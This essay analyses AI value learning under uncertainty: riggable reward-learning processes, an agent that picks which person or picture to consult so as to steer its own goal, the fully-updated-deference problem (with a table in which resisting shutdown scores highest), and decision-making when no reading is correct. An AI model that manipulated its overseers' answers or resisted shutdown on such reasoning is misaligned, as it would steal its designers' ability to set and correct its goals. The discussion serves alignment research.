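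A child that knows its parents will disagree isn't learning at all. It chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

Asking a parent reveals which career was correct only if both parents would give the same answer. If their answers are independent, a child who asks its mother learns what she thinks, but her opinion decides the child's career only because the child happened to ask her rather than the other parent.

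### How agents exploit their own questions

Suppose a child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" when asked which career it should pursue. The child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", but asking its mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is correct. It will still ask her, because that gives it 10 − 1 = 9, while asking its father gives it 1. Yet each reward function, taken separately, gives a higher reward for asking the father, because that avoids the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss of this kind. They also show that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept one.

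Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal, so that it will want its own side to lose. Either way, it is equally likely to end up wanting White or Black to win, so the process is unriggable. But it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win, so the agent reverses its goal.

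If we allow enough environments and strange enough goals, Armstrong and colleagues can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions and therefore the same behaviour. Let $R_B$ be the banker's reward function and $R_D$ the doctor's. For the child with independent parents, the construction makes the correct goal $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B-\tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ if both parents would say "banker", $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D-\tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ if both would say "doctor", and $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B+\tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", averaging over the father's two possible answers gives exactly $R_B$.

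So we can always describe such a child as discovering a fact, but only by giving it goals that nobody would have attributed to it. A child whose parents both favour banking would have to regard success as a doctor as bad. This is a good reason not to infer that an agent had something to find out just because it asks questions and acts on the answers.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. The agent starts one step from its father and two steps from its mother, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The money is worth 10 if the goal is banking, the stethoscope is worth 1 if the goal is medicine, and each step loses 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits and treats the two goals as equally likely until then. The counterfactual agent takes the correct goal to be the one its mother would name if it visited her, whether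 or not it does. The researchers scored both agents by the mother's answer.

| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father doctor | Visits its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent | Asks its father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
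| They agree, with an even chance of either answer | Asks its father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the standard agent knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them, because until it asks, half of its goal is still to get the money. When it knows that its mother will say "banker", it walks over to ask her, because only an answer it has heard can change its goal. One can work out all these figures by hand, so the experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it. But they do show that an agent can find the loopholes through ordinary trial-and-error training.

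### The note in the envelope

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent that has to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable process. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the note itself. Its builders could instead tell it to maximise whatever someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. It could still write its own note, but this wouldn't tell it what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

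To apply this to any learning process, we choose a default policy $\pi$ and define the correct goal as the one the process would have produced under that policy:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

The result is always uninfluenceable, but only because the agent's builders have already decided whose answer counts by choosing $\pi$. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, which made her the authority. A default of walking to the father would have been just as uninfluenceable, but would have made the other career correct whenever the parents disagreed.

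Armstrong and colleagues also say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so its builders have to settle a great deal in advance. They may also have to define words such as "asking" and "parent". If the agent goes through an ontological crisis, its new world model may have no obvious place for either concept.

### Putting the question to the designer

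The robot could ask the designer its question while showing her either a plan with the socket marked or a photograph of the door. If she already has a view about longer corridors, she will give the same answer whichever picture she sees. The robot can then learn her view by asking, like the child whose parents agree.

Suppose instead that she had no view, and that showing her the plan would lead her to say "square 3" and showing her the photograph would lead her to say "square 4". The robot is standing at the left wall and loses 0.1 for every step it takes, so it can get 0.8 on square 3 and 0.7 on square 4. If it maximises expected utility and treats her answer as correct, it will show her the plan. It could then truthfully report that she chose square 3. If her answer depended unpredictably on her mood instead, the robot couldn't steer her, but her answer would still depend on when it asked.

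People's answers often depend on how someone asks the question. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. Agreement was 73% when the interviewers had first asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union.

If the two groups of respondents were alike and the order pushed people in only one direction, then 36% would have agreed and 27% would have refused in either order, while the answers of the other 37% would have depended on the order. The survey would then have helped to create the opinions of that 37%, rather than only measuring them.

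According to the essay, such people's values are underdetermined, and it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one. But some respondents may have cared about fairness all along, and noticed only after the question about American journalists that fairness required the same freedom for communists. If so, answering that question first reminded them of something they already valued, and their answers in that order were better evidence of their values. An interviewer could test this by showing people both questions before they answered either. If the order still made a difference, the case for underdetermined values would be stronger.

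The robot can run a similar check by asking its designer several times. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that she has a settled view, and that otherwise each answer is like the toss of a fair coin. Two matching answers raise the probability of a settled view to 2/3, and four raise it to 8/9. In practice, matching answers are weaker evidence than this, because people remember what they said and like to be consistent. A note she wrote before the robot asked would be more useful.

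An answer she makes up on the spot may still settle where the robot should stand, if the robot's job is to do what she wants now. But the robot should then be careful how it asks, because by choosing which picture to show her, it would be making the decision itself.

### How thinking can change a probability

The designer may want to think before she answers, which can help even if she observes nothing new.

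Standard probability theory assumes that people already see everything that follows from what they believe, but nobody does. Someone might assign a probability of 0.6 to 2,047 being prime after checking that it isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13. If she then works out that 23 × 89 = 2,047, her probability falls to zero, although she has only found a consequence of what she already knew about arithmetic.

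Thinking can settle what a goal requires in the same way. Suppose the designer is sure the robot must be able to reach the socket, which it can do only from squares 3 and 4. She is also sure it must stay at least two steps from the door at the right end, which rules out squares 4 and 5. She may not have noticed that together these requirements leave only square 3. She would get this answer whichever requirement she considered first, so thinking would reveal what her requirements had already settled.

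It is less clear what thinking does when her requirements conflict or leave several squares open. She then has to drop or add a requirement, and her existing beliefs may not determine which one.

### Whether reflection converges

Someone unsure of her values may hope that enough reflection would reveal them. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in a series arguing against objective moral truth, examines this hope. It describes a person's idealised values as those she would hold if she were "perfectly wise and informed".

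Making this definite requires describing how she would reflect. In the essay's example, she is in a comfortable house by a lake with an extremely capable AI adviser. She can talk to simulated philosophers, or set up experiments in virtual reality to see what a copy of herself would value after reading the same books in a different order.

If every run of this procedure would lead her to the same values, they are there for her to discover. But her values may be under-defined, so that even someone who knew everything about her would find no single correct account of them. In that case, she might remain unsure however long she reflected, or small changes in the procedure might lead her to very different values, each of which she would hold with confidence.

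The essay treats one form of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, as a prediction that sophisticated reasoners would agree after ideal reflection. Some evidence suggests they would agree at least partially. By the early nineteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had argued for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts and concern for animals. Careful thought seems to have led him to views that many others later adopted. This evidence is fairly weak, since people today single out Bentham partly because he agreed with them.

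However, the essay argues that there are several equally defensible ways to make a notion such as "doing good impartially" precise. It compares this to someone who sets out to become as fit as possible and learns that the ideal body for a marathon differs from the ideal body for a 100-metre sprint. The idea of fitness doesn't determine which she should aim for, though one may appeal to her more.

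*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a similar pattern in philosophical arguments. Two philosophers agree that a popular principle implies a controversial conclusion, but one accepts the conclusion while the other finds it unacceptable and rejects the principle. The essay suggests that chance influences which positions philosophers end up with, though it acknowledges that the least coherent ideas tend to disappear.

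The two views can be combined, since people may converge on the wrongness of slavery but never on population ethics, such as whether it is good to create more happy people. But this is not very encouraging for an agent in an ontological crisis. The cases it has to resolve are the ones its goal never had to cover, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for those cases.

### New cases and latent values

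Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people can't simply discover what they value in situations they have never considered. People have limited minds and start life with an incomplete picture of the world, so they sometimes meet such situations and have no attitude towards them. Ammann thinks their values change when they form one.

She distinguishes this from the unfolding of a latent value, which the person had all along without knowing it. The test is whether the change could have gone differently. For example, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to support a state with a monopoly on force because it keeps the peace. If one of these outcomes was inevitable, the child's latent values already determined it and observers didn't know them. But if the outcome depended on the child's later experiences, there was no such fact to know, and the child's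 values changed.

One objection is that only superficial values change. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when she learns that it is empty, but she still likes chocolate. Perhaps a person who learns to love poetry has also just found a new way to get pleasure. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value that stayed the same, so the objection can explain any change but can't predict which changes will happen. This is a good reply to anyone who says the deeper value is pleasure, but it is less effective against the yellow box example, where the deeper value is a liking for chocolate, which is specific and easy to check.

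Her argument from new situations is also a little too quick. She says that people could hold a latent value for every future case only if their model of the world already contained everything they would ever evaluate. But a rule can cover cases that nobody has imagined. A robot that always finds its place by counting two steps from the left wall has never represented a five-square corridor, yet its rule already implies that it should stop on square 3. So the newness of a case doesn't show that the agent's attitude to it was undetermined. That depends on whether anything about the agent already favoured one answer.

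### When the order of thinking matters

Suppose the designer wanted the robot to be two steps from the left wall and one step from the right wall, and cared about each requirement for its own sake. Square 3 met both requirements in the old corridor, but in the new one she has to drop one. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* mentions a model of deliberation in which a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she gets them to fit together. If the designer thinks about the left wall first, she will settle on square 3 and become attached enough to that answer to give up the other requirement when she considers the right wall. If she starts with the right wall, she will settle on square 4, though she may reason just as carefully.

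A robot that treats her conclusion as settling the matter then has an influenceable learning process. When she concludes "square 3", the robot gives "third from the left" a probability of 1. If the process were uninfluenceable, the formula would require $\eta$ to give that reading a probability of 1 in every environment that is still possible. But in an environment where starting from the right would have led her to square 4, $\eta$ would also have to give the other reading a probability of 1. So the process is uninfluenceable only if, in every environment the robot thinks possible, all the ways she might reflect lead to the same conclusion.

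If the robot also knows which order leads to which square, the process is riggable, because the robot can pick its goal by choosing which end of the plan to send her first.

None of this applies if she is trying to recover an intention she once had. Her conclusion is then evidence about that intention. The order of her thoughts may affect her conclusion, but the robot can allow for that as it would for a faulty instrument. The problem arises when her reflection is supposed to make one reading correct.

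Fixing the procedure in advance would remove the influence. For example, the correct square might be the one she would choose after a weekend alone, considering the arguments in alphabetical order. This procedure is uninfluenceable, but it is hard to see why that weekend should have special authority. The essay lists many other choices about the procedure, such as whether she has company, whether she may enhance her own reasoning and how the AI adviser words its answers. Someone who can make these choices must already have convictions about how to reason well. The essay's question is why she couldn't form convictions about what to value just as early.

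In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) similarly argues that a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become in ideal conditions, and has to create herself actively, often in the here and now. His argument is most persuasive where the outcome of reflection depends on the path it takes, but the designer who hasn't yet noticed that her requirements leave only square 3 doesn't need to create anything.

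The robot can learn something even from path-dependent reflection. If the designer would reject squares 1, 2 and 5 however she approached the question, the robot can rule them out. Only the choice between squares 3 and 4 depends on the order of her thoughts.

### When the robot has nothing left to ask

An agent unsure of its goal has a reason to consult anyone who knows more about it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded, hopes to use this to keep AI systems under human control. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the idea with the example of an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

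Suppose an AI is unsure which of three products it should make. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off, which is strong evidence that blue paperclips were wrong. The AI could now guess between the other two products, with an even chance of being right, or it could let her switch it off and leave people to pursue what they really want. It should let her if people would then achieve more than half of what the AI could achieve if it knew its true goal.

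Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that the AI would do better to refuse to be switched off, find out what people want, and then pursue the goal itself. This is the problem of fully updated deference.

For example, suppose the robot in the corridor gives each reading a probability of 0.5. If the designer switched it off and did the job another way, the result would be worth 0.7 under whichever reading is correct. Questioning her lowers the robot's payoff by 0.1 and reveals for certain which reading is correct.

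| What the robot does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Anchors itself now | 0.5 |
| Lets the designer switch it off | 0.7 |
| Resists, questions her and then anchors itself | 0.9 |

Letting the person switch the robot off is better than having the robot guess her goal, but worse than having it ask her first. Once the robot knows the answer, further input from her doesn't help it.

Making her answers uninformative wouldn't solve the problem. If nothing she says or does can tell the robot which reading is correct, it has little reason to think she would choose better than it can. There are exceptions. For example, she might know how to do the job without being able to explain it, and the robot might have to stand aside to see what she does. But it would learn from watching her too, and eventually it would have nothing more to learn.

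The robot can safely stop asking the woman which square she meant once it has learned the right goal. But it could misinterpret her answers and then stop listening to her.

Suppose she counts from the right and says "the second square", but the robot is certain that she counts from the left. It concludes that she wants square 2, and it only becomes more confident each time she repeats herself. If she reaches for the off switch, it has to treat this as a slip or a change of mind, because it has ruled out the possibility that she counts from the right.

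A robot with more doubt about its own understanding would do better. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.05 to her counting from the right. Hearing "the second square" again doesn't change this, because she would say the same thing either way. But suppose it also thinks she would reach for the switch with probability 0.9 if it were heading for the wrong square, and 0.01 if it were heading for the right one. If she reaches for it, the probability that she counts from the right rises to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.0095), or about 0.83, and the robot should turn back. This works only because the robot had already considered the correct explanation. It would still ignore her if it had misunderstood her in a way it hadn't considered.

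*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports several replies by Stuart Russell to MIRI's argument. He thinks the argument undersells the progress involved in having an AI search for human values. Guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number is hard, but a programmer can write a method for finding it and prove the method correct. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human preferences would be much simpler than a list of them. But he answered that if the rule leads the AI to the wrong goal, the AI will pursue that goal as stubbornly as if its programmers had written it in directly.

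Russell also maintained that the AI would let itself be switched off in the end. He said the proposal is hard to understand without considering an AI that starts with only weak opinions about what people want and gradually converges. This is reassuring if the AI's hypotheses include the truth and it interprets the evidence correctly, since it should then converge on the right goal. Yudkowsky's argument is about cases where either condition fails, and it seems to succeed in those cases. Uncertainty about a goal gives an agent a reason to consult people only while it expects to learn from their answers, and it can stop expecting this before it understands what they want.

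The designer might also tell the robot that she never thought about five squares. Its probabilities might then stay at 0.5 for good, but it would have no reason to keep asking her what she used to want. It would have a reason to consult her only if its goal lets her decide now. Her decision would then make a square correct, and the robot could gain by influencing her, as the child could by choosing which parent to ask. Its builders could prevent this by defining the correct square as the one she would choose from a plain drawing of the corridor, with neither the socket nor the door marked. The robot would then gain nothing by showing her a different picture.

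## Deciding how long to wait when the question may have no answer

A designer who admits that she never thought about five squares saves the robot a long search. Usually, though, nobody tells an agent whether its question has an answer. If the robot searches her office and finds nothing, she may never have had a view, or her notes may be in a drawer it hasn't opened yet. Because it can't tell which, it needs a rule for when to stop looking.

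### How long to keep looking

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes such problems as choosing when to take a given action based on what one has observed so far.

Let $r$ be the robot's probability that some observation within its reach would settle the reading. If one would, let $s$ be the chance that the robot makes it in any one period. A silent period is one in which the robot looks and finds nothing. Every period will be silent if no observation can settle the reading. If one can, each has a probability of $1-s$ of being silent. By Bayes' theorem, after $n$ silent periods the robot's probability is

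$$r_n=\frac{r(1-s)^n}{r(1-s)^n+1-r}$$

Suppose $r=0.5$ and $s=0.3$. Learning the reading raises the robot's payoff by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, and each period of looking lowers it by 0.03. Before subtracting that 0.03, the expected gain from one more period is $r_n\times0.3\times0.5$.

| Silent periods so far | Probability that an observation can settle the reading | Expected gain from one more period |
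|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.029 |

After four silent periods, the robot should anchor itself, because the expected gain from waiting another period is smaller than the loss from waiting. It only has to look one period ahead because the expected gain keeps falling, so if the next period isn't worth waiting for, no later one will be. Before the robot starts, this plan has a 38% chance of finding the answer and an expected value of 0.092 after subtracting the losses from waiting.

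The robot should stop once $r_n$ falls below $0.03/(0.3\times0.5)=0.2$, wherever it started. The starting value determines how long that takes.

| Initial $r$ | Silent periods before stopping | Expected value of the plan after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.092 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.194 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.320 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.400 |

A robot that starts with $r=1$ never stops, because the formula keeps $r_n$ at 1 however many periods are silent. If $r$ starts below 1, the wait grows much more slowly than the gain. Iida (1984) notes that a large enough reward can justify searching until one finds the target, but for a robot that starts at $r=0.5$, multiplying the gain by a hundred lengthens the wait only from four silent periods to eighteen.

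Even a factual question may not be worth waiting for if the answer would take too long to arrive. If $s$ were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the robot would start looking only if $r$ were above 0.6.

The model assumes that the gain and the cost stay the same and that both squares remain available. It also assumes that each period either settles the reading completely or reveals nothing, that the robot knows $s$, and that $s$ never changes. But $s$ often does change. Suppose the designer's notes, if they exist, are in one of ten folders, and the robot opens one folder per period. The chance that the notes exist starts at 50%. After nine empty folders, that chance has fallen to 9%, but the chance of finding them in the next folder has risen from 5% to 9%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) discuss this counterintuitive pattern in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*.

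The robot then has to look beyond the next folder. Opening the first folder has an expected gain of 0.025 but a loss of 0.03, so a robot that considered only that folder would never begin. Yet a plan to open all ten if necessary has an expected net gain of 0.0175, because the gains from the later folders exceed the losses from opening them.

There may also be several places to look. Ross's *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* studies an object hidden in one of several boxes. Searching box $i$ costs $c_i$ and finds the object with probability $\alpha_i$ if it is there. If $p_i$ is the current probability that the object is in box $i$ and the reward is the same for every box, the best strategy is either to search the box with the highest $\alpha_ip_i/c_i$ or to stop. Suppose the answer has a 30% chance of being in the designer's notes and a 15% chance of being in her logbooks. Searching the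 notes costs 0.03 and has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there, which gives a ratio of 5. Searching the logbooks costs 0.02 and has an 80% chance, which gives a ratio of 6. If the robot searches at all, it should start with the logbooks, even though the notes are twice as likely to contain the answer.

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) instead models a researcher who chooses among different projects, at most one of which can succeed. In this model, if it is optimal to start, it is optimal to continue until success, even though success may never come. So four periods is the right limit for one particular kind of search, and an agent should check that its own search is of that kind.

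### Giving up too early and waiting for nothing

An agent that mistakes a factual question for a conceptual one sets $r$ too low, undervalues waiting and ends the inquiry too early. The servants in 1750 would make this mistake if they treated "Is XYZ water?" as only a question about the word "water" and let the visitor fill the tank with XYZ.

An agent can also set $r$ too high, overvalue waiting, and so wait for data on a question that no data can settle. The jade collector's heirs would do this if they kept commissioning chemical analyses. This mistake can be hard to notice because new data keep arriving. A robot that measures its corridor ever more precisely learns something every day, so it may believe it is making progress even though it is no closer to answering its question.

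If an observation could have settled the reading, then with $s=0.3$ the robot would have needed 3.3 periods on average to find the answer and would have lost 0.1 by waiting, so a robot that anchored itself at once lost an average of 0.4. If no observation could have settled the reading, the robot lost 0.03 in each period it waited, and would have had to wait more than thirteen periods to lose as much. The robot can also stop waiting whenever it realises its mistake, but once anchored it can't detach itself. Both differences favour some patience at the start.

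The robot does best to limit how long it looks. If 0.5 is the right value for $r$, a robot that uses 0.1 anchors itself at once and forgoes 0.092, while one that uses 0.9 looks for up to eleven periods and loses 0.061 compared with the best plan. Committing to look for up to fourteen periods would be worse than not looking at all, and a robot certain that an answer exists could keep looking, and losing, forever.

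### What should change the estimate

Silence is evidence that the question has no answer only if the robot did something that could have produced one. If the robot spends a week reading the thermometer on the corridor wall, that week doesn't count as a silent period and shouldn't change $r$.

The tests for conceptual questions can change $r$ much faster than periods without an answer can. Suppose two engineers stop using the phrase "square 3" and look for a factual disagreement behind their dispute. Suppose also that they find one 80% of the time if an observation can settle the reading, and 20% of the time if none can, since people sometimes convince themselves that they disagree about a fact. If they find nothing, $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, about as far as it would after four periods without an answer, and the robot has nothing to gain by waiting. If they find a disagreement, $r$ rises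 to 0.8 and the robot should be prepared to search for up to eight periods. Running the test before the search is therefore worth about 0.035 to the robot, and the test may take only an afternoon.

The most convincing result is a specific observation, such as a note about the socket, that would be more likely on one reading than the other. An agent that can't describe any such observation should lower $r$, but not to zero, because it may have failed to think of one. If the designer turned out to have had a settled view on seven of the last ten similar questions, about 0.7 is a reasonable starting value for $r$. A search can also raise $r$ without settling the question. If the robot finds an empty envelope labelled "longer corridors", it still doesn't know where to stand, but it has learned that the designer thought about the problem.

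If the robot finds no evidence of what the designer meant, it can't tell whether she had a view that left no trace or never had one. If she had a view, $p$ is still the probability that she meant "third from the left", and the robot can maximise expected utility as usual. If she had none, and nothing else favours either reading, it isn't obvious what $p$ measures or how the robot should choose.

### Choosing when no reading is correct

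J. Robert G. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, discusses a case of this kind from Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, and someone called Omega will come out. What happens inside is a borderline case of survival, so there is no fact about whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha, who cares only about himself, an investment that costs him a little now and will make Omega rich.

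| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

If the machine had a 50% chance of killing Alpha, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and rejecting would have −40, so he should invest. But in the Cabinet, Alpha already knows everything that will happen, and he has no probabilities to weight the columns with.

Williams uses "sharpening" to mean an acceptable way of making a vague claim precise. "Third from the left" and "second from the right" are sharpenings of "square 3". Under a rule called Caprice, an act is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening. A second rule, Randomize, requires the agent to choose arbitrarily, giving each act a probability that matches the share of sharpenings favouring it. Alpha may therefore invest or reject, and the robot may anchor itself on square 3 or square 4. Williams sets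 out to show that arbitrary choice in such cases can be rational, though he doesn't claim to prove that people should choose this way.

This differs from giving each reading a probability of 0.5. Suppose the robot could also straddle the line between the two squares, which would be worth 0.6 on either reading.

| | Third from the left | Second from the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor on square 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
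| Anchor on square 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Straddle the line | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A robot that treats its credences as ordinary probabilities should straddle the line. Caprice forbids this, because each reading ranks some other act higher. Williams accepts the same result for a patient on the borderline between life and death. Doctors may give the expensive treatment, which is best if the patient is alive, or no treatment, which is best if the patient is dead, but they may not hedge with a cheap and mediocre treatment. Hedging makes sense when one might be wrong about something, and on this view there is no fact about whether the patient is alive for the doctors to be wrong about.

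Adam Elga found that these rules have trouble with waiting. Suppose someone offers the robot a bonus of 0.05 to wait one period before choosing. The robot knows that it will then choose at random, so waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 on each reading. One of the squares is worth 1 now on each reading, so waiting is forbidden on both. This is absurd, because the robot could collect the bonus and still go to whichever square it liked.

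Williams agrees that the robot should take the bonus and offers several repairs. The boldest, which he calls mind-making, treats an arbitrary choice as a judgement. If there is no fact about what the goal requires, there is also no fact about which choice is rational. On each reading, we can then assume that a rational robot will go to the square that reading favours. Waiting with the bonus is worth 1.05 on both readings, so the robot should wait. By the same reasoning, waiting at a loss of 0.03 is worth 0.97, so the robot shouldn't wait unless it gets something else in return.

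On this view, the agent settles the reading by choosing one, and that choice binds it afterwards. Suppose Alpha invests and the broker then offers to cancel the deal for half the money. If Alpha accepts, he ends up with 5 or −95, which is worse than rejecting the original offer whether or not he is Omega. So once he has chosen to invest, he should stop considering the sharpening on which investing was a mistake. Similarly, a robot that drills holes for its anchor in square 3 and then moves to square 4 has wasted time under either reading.

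Williams also distinguishes choosing arbitrarily from deciding to toss a coin. Tossing a coin is an attempt to stay neutral, so it doesn't commit the agent to anything, and his rules forbid it even when Alpha would get a small bonus for it. It is hard to see how the two would differ in a robot whose arbitrary choices come from a random number generator. Its designer could program it to stick to the result.

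### Whether the probabilities can stay

One could instead keep ordinary probabilities by holding that one reading is correct. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which depend on how the whole community uses them. He argues that nobody can know where the boundaries are, because slight changes in usage would move them, and a belief that happened to be right could easily have been wrong. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams, 2017) discusses this view as a way of reducing indeterminacy to ordinary uncertainty. The view would justify straddling the line, because the robot would be unsure about a real fact, but it wouldn't justify waiting, because nobody could discover that fact. Williams objects that "permissible" would keep its meaning even if people used it quite differently, so Williamson's explanation doesn't fit moral terms. That objection has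 little force against "square 3", whose meaning plausibly depends on how people use it.

If there is no correct reading, the choice depends on what a borderline success is worth. Williams imagines a bower bird that values blue things and can acquire either one blue object or two that are borderline blue. Suppose only things that are truly blue count. On some theories, it is neither true nor false that a borderline object is blue, so the pair adds nothing. On others, it is both true and false, so the pair adds 2. On a third group of theories, truth comes in degrees. If each object is blue to degree 0.6, the pair adds 1.2 and the bird should take it. If the degree is 0.4, the pair adds 0.8 and the single blue object is better.

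Degrees of truth suit the robot best, because a square that fits one of two readings seems better than a square that fits neither and worse than one that fits both. Williams also finds that, among theories that revise classical logic, only those with degrees easily rank clear successes, borderline cases and clear failures correctly. If "square 3 is the goal square" is true to degree 0.5, anchoring there is worth 0.5, so the robot should straddle the line, which is worth 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as with ordinary probabilities, but the 0.5 no longer represents ignorance, so no observation can raise it to 1 by revealing the answer.

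Degrees also have problems. They depend on which readings one counts, so adding the two-thirds reading would change them. They also let a tiny bonus break a tie. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that someone torn between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity would still be torn if one donation grew by a penny. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that such conflicts are cases of indeterminacy, which would include a designer who cared about both walls for their own sake. But letting a tiny bonus decide seems harmless for the robot, since it has to go somewhere. Forbidding compromise seems worse, because an arbitrary choice between the squares would sacrifice one reading completely, while a position worth 0.95 on both readings would hardly annoy anyone.

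### Reasons to wait that remain

Even if no observation can settle which reading is correct, the robot can still benefit from learning facts that change what its acts are worth, as it did when it counted the squares. For example, it might discover that drilling into square 4 would cut a power cable and do so much damage that square 3 would be the best choice under both readings.

New options can also justify a delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each period that builders will remove the extra square, which would make the readings agree again. If a borderline success is worth 0.5, waiting one period gains an expected 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, more than the 0.03 lost by waiting. Under the mind-making view, the robot shouldn't wait, because a square worth 1 is already available on each reading, so the builders could not improve the outcome on either reading taken alone. This is another reason to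 prefer degrees, since turning an arbitrary choice into a clear success seems worth a small loss.

The robot should also look for acts that serve both readings. Williams gives the example of someone who has promised to bring the bower bird something blue and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Bringing the spoon clearly keeps the promise, so the person doesn't need to decide whether bringing the fork would. If such an act may soon become available, the robot has a reason to wait. While it waits, it can do whatever both readings require. For example, the way from the left wall to square 4 passes through square 3, so the robot can take its first two steps without choosing between the two squares.

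### The corridor from start to finish

Suppose the robot's goal is to anchor itself on square 3 of four, but its latest walk suggests there are five squares. It first compares the 0.5 it would gain by learning the correct interpretation with the 0.03 it loses for each period it waits. Even if an answer were guaranteed, waiting more than sixteen periods wouldn't be worthwhile.

The robot then checks its world model. It spends one period recounting the squares, because a miscount would remove the problem, and looking for signs that someone has moved a wall. It finds five squares and the original walls. De Blanc's method would now choose square 4, but the robot knows that this choice comes from how the method scores maps, so it keeps each reading at 0.5. Exploring the corridor further cannot settle which reading is correct.

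Next the robot considers whether its question is one of fact. It may be, since the designer may have had the socket or the door in mind. The robot also finds nothing in what it already knows about her requirements that rules out one of the squares. It sets $r$ at 0.5.

The robot's own walks in the old corridor fit both readings, so it spends two periods searching the designer's logbooks, which might show where she left other robots in longer corridors. It finds only corridors with four squares, and its $r$ falls to 0.33.

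The designer has moved away and left no address. If the robot could reach her, it would show her a plain drawing, to avoid influencing her answer, and ask whether she had ever thought about a longer corridor. Instead, it spends two periods asking her former colleagues whether she ever mentioned one. Nobody remembers anything, and $r$ falls to 0.19. Another period of asking would gain 0.029 on average and lose 0.03, so the robot stops.

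Before the robot does anything permanent, it checks the other reasons to wait. No builders are coming, the floor is equally sound on both squares, and the anchor won't fit across the line. The robot picks square 3. It has spent five periods and lost 0.15, so it would have done better to anchor itself at once, but it couldn't have known that when it started. It logs that it chose the square arbitrarily, so that nobody later takes its position as evidence of what the designer meant.
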